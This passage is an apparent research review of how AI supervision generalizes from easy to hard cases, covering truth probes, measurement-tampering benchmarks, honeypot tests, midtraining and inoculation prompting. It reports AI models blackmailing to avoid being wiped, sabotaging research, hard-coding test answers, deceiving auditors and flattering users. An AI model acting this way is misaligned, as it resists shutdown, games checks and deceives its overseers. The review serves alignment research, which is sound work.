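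They also consider training data like the publisher's 100 extra cases. A person operating the vault could stage thefts that fool an observer, then label them correctly. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one, the observer may check a few others and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets some training labels wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, still fits every label. It would fail only when an attack depends on something that people don't know. Similarly, copying the statistician would still fit the statistician's labels, even when those labels rule out copying the editor.

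### Is the truth easier to learn?

One reply is that the direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason. The translator needs only to find where the predictor represents the relevant facts. It may also need less computation, because it can reuse the predictor's work. Training that favours solutions that are simple or need little computation would then tend to produce the translator.

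Christiano and colleagues answer that the simulator's complexity depends only on the people it simulates, while the translator may become more complex as the predictor does. For example, if the predictor represents the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room requires a complicated translation. They are more hopeful about penalizing computation time, and they leave open whether some training set would give the translator a large enough advantage.

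Another reply is that truth has a distinctive structure that training can look for. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposes contrast-consistent search, which avoids people's labelling errors by using no human labels. It looks for a direction in a model's internal representations that assigns confident, opposite values to a statement and its negation.

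Features other than truth can also take opposite values on a claim and its negation. For example, "the editor would approve this" does so if the editor approves one and rejects the other. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this consistency condition, and describes experiments in which unsupervised methods found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. Whether a model learns to give true answers may therefore depend on how salient truth is compared with the other features that fit the data.

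Most of the exam experiments can't show whether a model learned to give the right answer or the answer a knowledgeable person would approve, because on exam questions these are usually the same. A high SGR is therefore compatible with either behaviour. A useful test needs cases where the two answers differ.

### Reward models that did not learn to follow instructions

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built such tests for reward models. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, then measured its accuracy across 69 pairs of training and test sets.

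The model did well on many of the test sets that were simply very different from the training data. After training on Python programming tasks, it chose the right response to 84% of US history questions. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it was right on about 75% of much harder ones.

Other test sets separated following instructions from behaviours that usually go with it. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response when the prompt offered a reward, such as $100, for disobeying. They also tended to favour accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. A model that had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction would have done neither.

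The reward model's choices matched a simple rule on 70% of test examples: pick the response to which the original language model assigned a higher probability. The reward model chose the right response only 66% of the time, so its choices were closer to this rule than to the intended behaviour. Clymer and colleagues checked whether the model had learned the rule from the training examples but found little support for that. They suggest instead that features common in pre-training text are more salient to the model, though their evidence for this is weak.

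Larger models did better on the test sets that were merely different, but on average they did no better on those that separated the behaviours. Clymer and colleagues also compared seven ways of training a reward model on 15 of the hardest pairs. The best was near or below chance on six of the pairs. They chose these 15 partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, so the pairs are unrepresentative. The models are also old. A model could do well on every task by imitating human judgement, so the results may not extend to work that people can't judge.

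### Probes on models that give false answers

Researchers can also test what a linear probe learns from easy cases. If a model represents the truth even when its output is false, a probe trained on easy cases might recover that truth. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking 0.

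In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In one set, Bob's labels marked a sum correct only if its first digit was one too high.

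The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. As with the publisher's easy cases, the training labels fitted both "this is true" and "the model will output this". The best type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own labels. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts reached 0.87 on her hard questions, so the probe trained on easy questions closed about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87.

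Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's accuracy on data like its training data was close to the best layer's, a choice that requires no labels for hard cases. They also found that leaving out the hard questions helped contrast-consistent search, even though the method didn't use their labels. It closed 54% of the gap when run only on Alice's easy questions, compared with 15% when run on all the questions.

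This is good evidence that training on easy examples can recover the truth from a model that gives false answers. But the fine-tuning had also taught each model to give correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in a model trained only on flawed labels.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can also learn the wrong one of two such rules. Each prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but reverse for a rival. In prompts from an ally, the true answer is always the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained probes on these prompts alone and tested them on prompts from a rival. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival every time, the probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.006, so it ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. When the training data also included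 rival prompts labelled with the true bit, the AUROC was 1.000.

The information was therefore still in the model, but the probe trained on ally prompts had learned to read something else. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. As in the experiments with Alice and Bob, the probe's layer mattered. In the models where the last-layer probe reversed the rankings, probes trained only on ally prompts generally ranked the answers correctly at some earlier layers.

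A probe's accuracy on easy cases did not show which rule it had learned. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly. On the same rival prompts, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Similar failures occur with more natural kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that truth is strongly correlated with compliance in the data it examines, and that confusing the two can explain some earlier probes' failures. But this confusion can't be the whole explanation, because one probe on Gemma 4 passed all three tests for it almost perfectly, yet had an AUROC of 0.171 when both the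 true and the false answers appeared under instructions to play a character who gets facts wrong.

### When the measurements can be fooled

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the diamond example into an experiment. They generated short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a simulated vault, followed by three checks for the diamond. One check prints the vault's contents and looks for the word "Diamond", so a program can fool it by making the vault always print as if it held a diamond. The other two checks measure how hard and how shiny the contents are. To pass all three without a diamond, a program has to fool those as well, for example by leaving behind a rock as hard as a diamond.

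The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, whose simple actions never produced a false pass, and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 10% of the untrusted programs passed every check even though the diamond was gone. The task was to rank real successes above these fake ones without labels distinguishing the two. Three other datasets posed similar problems: stories about an AI system that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, and an artificial task about revised texts.

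The trusted cases fit both "the diamond is there" and "all the checks pass". On the stories, probes trained only on trusted cases had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

The more successful methods also used the untrusted cases. One trained a probe to recognize cases in which the checks disagreed, since a failed attempt at tampering often fools some checks but not others. It then used the probe to look for tampering in cases that passed every check. This method did best on the stories and clearly beat simple methods on the revised texts, but in both settings it did worse than a probe trained on correct labels. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple ones. No method clearly did so on the computer functions, where the models also had trouble predicting the test results.

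These methods had information about hard cases but not their true answers. The publisher couldn't use the same approach with only one label per study, because there would be no disagreements between checks to learn from.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also uses unlabelled cases. Its method learns several different rules that all fit the training labels, then uses a small amount of extra information to choose between them. The paper tests the method on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in which the misleading feature always matches the correct label. Ordinary training and group DRO cannot distinguish the two there, because the training set contains no group in which they differ. For the publisher, the extra information could be a few correct labels for cases where the candidate rules disagree.

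### Three tests with less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues' number-comparison probe, which could distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones, was part of a broader test of easy training and unsupervised methods. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too convenient because truth is the most salient feature in the data, the training examples contain similar numbers of true and false statements, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

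The set-up resembles the position of an overseer who can't label hard cases. Each method had a Llama 3.1 base model and could use labelled easy cases (the number comparisons), unlabelled hard cases, or both. The unsupervised methods included contrast-consistent search and a form of prompting that reuses the model's own answers as examples for its next round. The researchers used the hard cases' correct labels only to score the results and to estimate the best achievable performance.

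The first test added salient features unrelated to truth. The most damaging was a character in the prompt who agreed with one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how salient the feature is to the model.

Features that occurred naturally in the data caused worse failures. One dataset contained political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, including the probe trained on number comparisons. That probe's training labels were all correct, but none of its examples involved politics, so they couldn't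 rule out this confusion. In a similar test on online comments, most methods tracked how toxic a comment was at least as closely as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

The second test used unbalanced training data, since real threats are usually rare. The hard cases were sequences of ten computer commands, and 50%, 99% or 100% of those in the training set were safe. At 99% and 100%, no method that used this set had an AUROC above 0.75. The number-comparison probe didn't use the set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it, and with the 70-billion-parameter model it did better than all of those methods. This is an advantage of easy training, because an overseer can balance easy cases but can't balance hard cases without knowing their labels. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the probe did worse than contrast-consistent search did on balanced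 data.

Imbalance wasn't always harmful. To the researchers' surprise, unsupervised probes did at least as well on GSM8K solutions that were all wrong as on a balanced set. When all the solutions were correct, the probes did much worse.

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and scores in between to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the GSM8K solutions, with both kinds of statement counted equally:

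relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²),

where G stands for the scores on GSM8K solutions, P for those on political opinions, and μ for the average score of each. The result is 50% if both kinds get the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% if all the opinions get scores near the middle of the GSM8K range. Every easy-trained or unsupervised method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the GSM8K solutions.

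A low score can have more than one cause. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. The prompting method treated the opinions as ordinary factual questions and marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Combining probes and combining methods

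One of the two remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was ensembling, which combines the scores of many probes in the hope that some of them track the truth. They used up to 256 probes and weighted each by either its agreement with the rest of the ensemble or its accuracy on the number comparisons. Agreement is a poor guide if most of the probes track the same irrelevant feature. Weighting by accuracy on easy cases avoids that problem, but it can't distinguish between two probes that differ only on hard cases.

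The other remedy was to train a single probe to minimise a weighted sum of its error on labelled number comparisons and the contrast-consistent search loss on unlabelled hard cases. The hard cases were meant to show which features matter in the task, while the labels on the easy comparisons were meant to exclude features unrelated to truth.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across the three tests. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's representations were the only methods that avoided confusing factual accuracy with political leaning, but they didn't solve the corresponding problem with online comments.

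The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. They tested prompting and linear probes, but not fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method. A fine-tuned model might learn to use the truth where a probe fails to find it, or it might learn the wrong rule more thoroughly. Some of the data were unrealistic, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics, which some methods could separate by topic. They also didn't consider an AI system that deliberately interferes with attempts to find out what it knows.

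The researchers could see the failures in these tests only because they had correct labels for the hard cases. They warn that someone might use an unsupervised method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, and find out only after a catastrophic failure that the method doesn't work. A method trained on easy cases carries the same risk, since it can be perfectly accurate on those cases whichever rule it has learned.

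## Does alignment training generalize better when its scenarios do not resemble the test?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported better results from alignment training when the data looked quite different from the scenarios in which earlier models had failed. Scenarios like those are a natural starting point, since developers can't train on every situation an AI agent will face. But if a model refuses to commit blackmail in every training scenario, it may have learned to act ethically or only to recognize that kind of scenario.

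### Near-copies of the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In that test, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the person about to wipe it is having an affair. Two other tests gave the models an opportunity to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

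Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model worked as an agent, it relied on what it had learned about AI systems in pre-training, including from science fiction in which they behave badly. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

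The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on Claude-generated scenarios that closely copied the honeypots. In all of the roughly 10,000 training transcripts, the assistant resisted the temptation. The average rate of misaligned behaviour on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. For a second version, they added an instruction when generating the answers, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act transparently, and removed it before training. The assistant still always resisted in these transcripts, but it discussed its ethical reasons more. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

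The low rate was misleading, because Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits, which cover a broader range of failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the audits because the two models differ in many other ways.

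The best training set was "difficult advice", conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why such a decision should involve other people, and suggests ways to speed up approval. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the honeypots as with 85 million tokens of near-copies. It also had the best overall score in an older version of the audit.

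### Different scenarios or better explanations?

The advice data differed from the first near-copies in its scenarios and its answers. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues also tested a version of the data without the rewriting.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on honeypots |
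|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, ordinary answers | About 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, answers drafted under an instruction | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Near-copies, answers drafted under an instruction | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice, answers drafted under an instruction | Not reported | 19% |
| Advice, answers drafted and then rewritten | 3 million | About 1% |

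When the training scenarios were near-copies of the test, better answers reduced the rate from 15% to 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. In the advice scenarios, rewriting the answers reduced the rate from 19% to 1%. The near-copies are the cleaner test of explanations because the assistant resists the temptation in both versions, whereas rewriting may also have improved the advice itself.

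No comparison isolates the effect of the scenarios. The closest one compares near-copies of the test with advice data, using answers that Claude drafted under an instruction and did not rewrite. The near-copies did much better, at 3% against 19%, but that dataset was probably several times larger and the instructions differed. The advice data's efficiency at 3 million tokens and its better audit score might therefore come from the rewriting, which the near-copies never had. Most of the measured gain came from better answers, and the benefit of unfamiliar scenarios is plausible but unproven.

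"Out of distribution" here also means unlike the honeypots, which are only a stand-in for deployment. People often ask an AI for advice, while few agents will find evidence of an affair in the emails of someone about to wipe them. The advice data may well be closer to the deployment distribution than the near-copies of the honeypots are. If so, the result is a reason not to trust scores on a stand-in after training on it, rather than evidence for training on data unlike deployment.

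In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues made training more like agentic work by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests in a chat. Honeypot scores improved slightly faster with these additions, even though the tools were never useful.

### Teaching principles through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that contained no conversations with a user. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, and stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and then fine-tuned it on general chat data. Training on a large set that emphasized positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both rates are for an experimental model on one honeypot, so the 65% isn't comparable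 with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The documents did not target blackmail. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI set boundaries or coped with self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked.

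Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied a similar method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Midtraining is an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on many AI-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

In their simplest experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a belief in affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first model then preferred affordable things in areas such as art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The cheese conversations fitted both values, just as easy cases can fit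 two behaviours, and the earlier documents determined which value the model learned.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on honeypots. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained, for example, how a fear of termination can distort judgement. They trained the models on documents about the spec, then on simple conversations without tools. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning, a strong alternative, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. But with up to 80,000 conversations, this alternative caught up on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may matter less when there is plenty of reasoning data.

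Li and colleagues compared a spec that contained only rules with two longer specs, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into more detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced misaligned behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

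### How fragile is the effect?

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a harder version of the cheese experiment. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. With this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

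This is a problem for the publisher, whose matched training set has 6% wrong labels, all favouring copying the editor. Documents about the importance of truth might steer a model that trains only on the 800 easy cases, but the 60 wrong labels in the matched set could easily undo their effect. The setting was artificial and most of the results come from single training runs, but the reversal appeared across several model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

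Midtraining also helped less with rules that were missing from the fine-tuning examples. When those examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% on one model and from 26% to 37% on another. The gains were smaller still when the midtraining documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them. An overseer who can describe the rules but can't demonstrate the right conduct in hard cases faces a similar limit.

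### Why did OpenAI find so little?

OpenAI tested documents that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had written for models with 6.9 billion parameters in *Alignment Pretraining*. Each document described an AI choosing either the aligned or the misaligned action. When aligned documents made up about 1% of the pre-training data, models chose misaligned actions on 9% of multiple-choice questions, down from 45%. On questions in the same format for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

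OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models came out in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic chats, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one without documents. In agentic tests, the three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

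The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference from Anthropic's results, since Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens. The content may explain some of it, because OpenAI's documents described how fictional AIs acted, whereas Anthropic's mostly discussed the principles of the model being trained. But Kutasov and colleagues also got a significant improvement from only 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs.

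The training after midtraining seems to matter more. Li and colleagues found that documents alone achieved far less than documents followed by examples of good conduct, and OpenAI left such examples out to isolate the effect of midtraining. Reinforcement learning may also have weakened that effect. When Baines and colleagues used examples that fitted both principles, midtraining increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that the benefits would last through training on mathematics and code.

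The studies also disagree less than their main results suggest. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly helped, and Anthropic's fall from 65% to 19% was measured on that test. Anthropic might have found smaller effects on OpenAI's other tests.

OpenAI's misaligned documents sometimes improved behaviour as much as the aligned ones or more, possibly because both kinds draw the model's attention to alignment. So if a model trained on documents behaves better than one trained on none, that doesn't show it absorbed the documents' values. The cheese experiment avoids this problem by comparing two sets of documents with different values.

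A team at Google DeepMind tried both of Anthropic's approaches on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Fine-tuning on advice-style chats improved behaviour on all four tests, which differed from the training data in features such as tool use and sustained pressure from a user. Midtraining helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's abilities. Early midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. An early version of the advice data had too many examples of the model asking for clarification, and the model trained on it asked for clarification even when someone asked what 1 + 1 is.

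### Training under an instruction that is later removed

Developers can also create a mismatch by leaving the training cases and answers unchanged but adding an instruction that is absent in deployment. In inoculation prompting, they instruct the model to show a trait they don't want it to have. Two groups developed the method at about the same time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

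One proposed explanation for inoculation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the training answers more probable. Suppose those answers are in capitalised Spanish. If the instruction already makes Spanish probable, the Spanish creates little pressure to change how the model behaves in general. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns them. In a test of this idea, a Qwen model was first taught that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

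The method can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow fault, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on data with flawed supervision. One dataset contained only programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, an example of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). Four instructions to write such programs were tried during training, and with two of them the model produced more correct solutions afterwards than it had before training. In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned ambience always had high ratings.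 Telling the model about this pattern during training prevented most of the loss of accuracy that the pattern would otherwise have caused. The method also reduced abuse in replies to online posts and flattery of users who were wrong.

Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers can use this to choose an instruction, but it isn't reliable. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave" reduced it much less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to draw out the unwanted trait at all, possibly because the models refuse harmful requests.

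The publisher could train on all 1,000 cases under an instruction to treat any study with an impressive-looking method as sound. The 60 wrong labels would then follow from the instruction, and the model might judge such studies properly once the instruction was removed. But someone would have to know about the editor's blind spot to write that instruction, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. The vaguer instruction "answer as the editor would" doesn't require this knowledge, but the correct labels follow from it too, so the model might learn less from them.

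### When the trait comes back

Inoculation can leave the unwanted trait in the model, where some prompts can still elicit it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt Hitler's persona when questions had a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. Training under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But when the test prompt included that instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different training instruction worked much better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

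Part of the problem was that the model hadn't written the training answers itself. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly while instructing it to do so. When they repeated that instruction in tests, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts most likely to revive a trait are those the model represents internally in much the same way as the training instruction. Using a made-up word as the instruction doesn't prevent this, since in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ordinary English synonyms for the word often revived the misbehaviour.

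These results also make the mechanism less certain. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work attributing part of the benefit to training with any fixed instruction, because the model ties what it learns to that instruction. This can't be the whole explanation, since irrelevant instructions did much worse in experiments by both Tan et al. and Wichers et al.

Both original papers used only supervised fine-tuning, and results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem during training but almost never did so after the instruction was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and cites evidence that the method protects only partially against reward hacking.

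Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, compared inoculation prompting with midtraining in the same setting. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with faulty tests, which taught it to cheat and made it more misaligned in general. An instruction that described cheating as acceptable prevented the wider misalignment. They then tried to prevent it by midtraining on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of cheating, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned (scores of 0.37 to 0.55) than models with no inoculation (0.25 to 0.36).

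Documents did work when Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating with particular ethical views that the model had not already connected with it. They conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones, such as the association between cheating and bad character. This fits the cheese experiment, where nothing in pre-training tied a taste for cream cheese to either set of values. It is less certain that the instruction works. Jose and Stastny note that an outside replication of the original reinforcement learning result found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

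## How can an overseer choose and check a training mix without labels for the hardest cases?

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had correct answers for the hard cases and used them to score the results. An overseer who lacks those answers still has to choose a training mix and decide whether the trained model is good enough to use.

### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues call the task that people want a model to perform the true task. A training proxy is a related task that is easier to train for. The publisher's true task is to assess every study that arrives, and its training proxy is to assess the 800 easy ones. Relying on the proxy involves three claims:

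1. Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task, so a model that assesses easy studies well also assesses hard ones well.
2. This link survives the shift from training to deployment, for example when next year's studies use new methods.
3. The performance itself survives that shift, so the model doesn't get worse at assessing studies of either kind.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two claims because developers can keep training a model on data from deployment. But that training also needs labels, and for hard studies it could train the model on more of the editor's mistakes.

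The main obstacle is the first claim, because nobody can directly measure how well skill at the proxy transfers to the true task without some way of judging the true task. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, either understanding generalization well enough to predict the transfer or getting better at judging the true task. Domain adaptation theory is far from making that prediction possible, since its bounds contain a term that no one can estimate without labels for hard cases.

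Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In an interview with Patel, published as *Dario Amodei* in February 2026, he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pre-training. Language models trained on narrow collections of text generalized poorly, and began to generalize well only when developers trained them on text from across the internet. Reinforcement learning likewise began with mathematics competitions, then added code and many other tasks, and he expects generalization to increase as the range of tasks widens. He said that skills already carried over substantially from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them, though he had a little doubt about uncheckable tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

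Bowkis and colleagues reply that some apparent examples of this transfer have another explanation. Models write well, but people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train directly on their feedback. Models' good writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The reply removes one piece of evidence for transfer but doesn't show that transfer fails, and Amodei gave no measurements in the interview that would show whether it happens. He was also talking mainly about ability. A model could become very good at work that people can't check and still give the answers its overseer would approve.

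Hase and colleagues concluded from their exam experiments that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. Their widest gap, from 3rd-grade to college questions, was larger than the jump from 3rd to 12th grade that other researchers had proposed as a demanding test. Wen and colleagues trained a version of a much stronger model, the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, without any human labels. Its average scores were comparable to those of a version trained on production-grade human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Both results make that conclusion more plausible, but in both cases the researchers could score the outcome.

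### A ladder of difficulty

An overseer can at least measure how well training on easy cases transfers to harder cases for which they can still get correct labels. They sort cases into levels of difficulty, train on the easiest levels, and test on the harder ones. If accuracy falls slowly from level to level, they might expect it to keep falling slowly beyond the hardest level they can test.

The figures in this example are invented. The publisher sorts its studies into six rungs by how much statistics they require, and trains a model on rungs 1 and 2. The overseer is now a team of the editor and a statistician, and the team's labels are all correct up to rung 4. The studies on rungs 5 and 6 use methods so new that the statistician makes systematic errors too. The table compares a model that has learned the intended behaviour with one that copies the team. Both models also make occasional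 slips that are unrelated to the team's errors and more common on higher rungs.

| Rung | Wrong labels | Intended behaviour: true accuracy / score against labels | Overseer-copying behaviour: true accuracy / score against labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 96% / 96% | 96% / 96% |
| 2 | 0% | 94% / 94% | 94% / 94% |
| 3 | 0% | 92% / 92% | 92% / 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| 5 | 20% | 88% / 73% | 73% / 88% |
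| 6 | 40% | 86% / 57% | 57% / 86% |

A straight line through the first four rungs predicts scores of 88% on rung 5 and 86% on rung 6. The model with the intended behaviour matches these predictions, but the model that copies scores 15 and 29 points lower. Labelling rungs 5 and 6 anyway would make things worse, because against those labels the copying model would fit the trend perfectly and the intended one would seem to fail, so the publisher would keep the wrong model.

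More labels on the lower rungs would measure the trend more precisely, but they would not reveal the problem. With 100 labels per rung, the margin of error on an accuracy of 90% is about six points, as large as the whole decline from rung 1 to rung 4. With 1,000 labels per rung, it is about two points.

To expose a model that copies the people who labelled its training set, a ladder needs at least one rung below the top where those people make systematic errors and someone else doesn't. Suppose the editor alone labels the training data and starts making systematic errors on rung 3. A model that copies the editor will then do badly on rung 3 when checked against the statistician's labels, though a model that copies the statistician would still pass.

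The order of the rungs is uncertain too. Hase and colleagues found only weak correlations between their measures of difficulty and recommend testing transfer with more than one measure. The publisher could build a second ladder ordered by length or number of reasoning steps, and distrust a training mix that does well on only one ladder. Canavan and colleagues recommend that test sets include the particular difficulties people expect in real use, such as misleading but prominent features. They add that a method that passes these tests may still fail, because real tasks can contain difficulties nobody foresaw.

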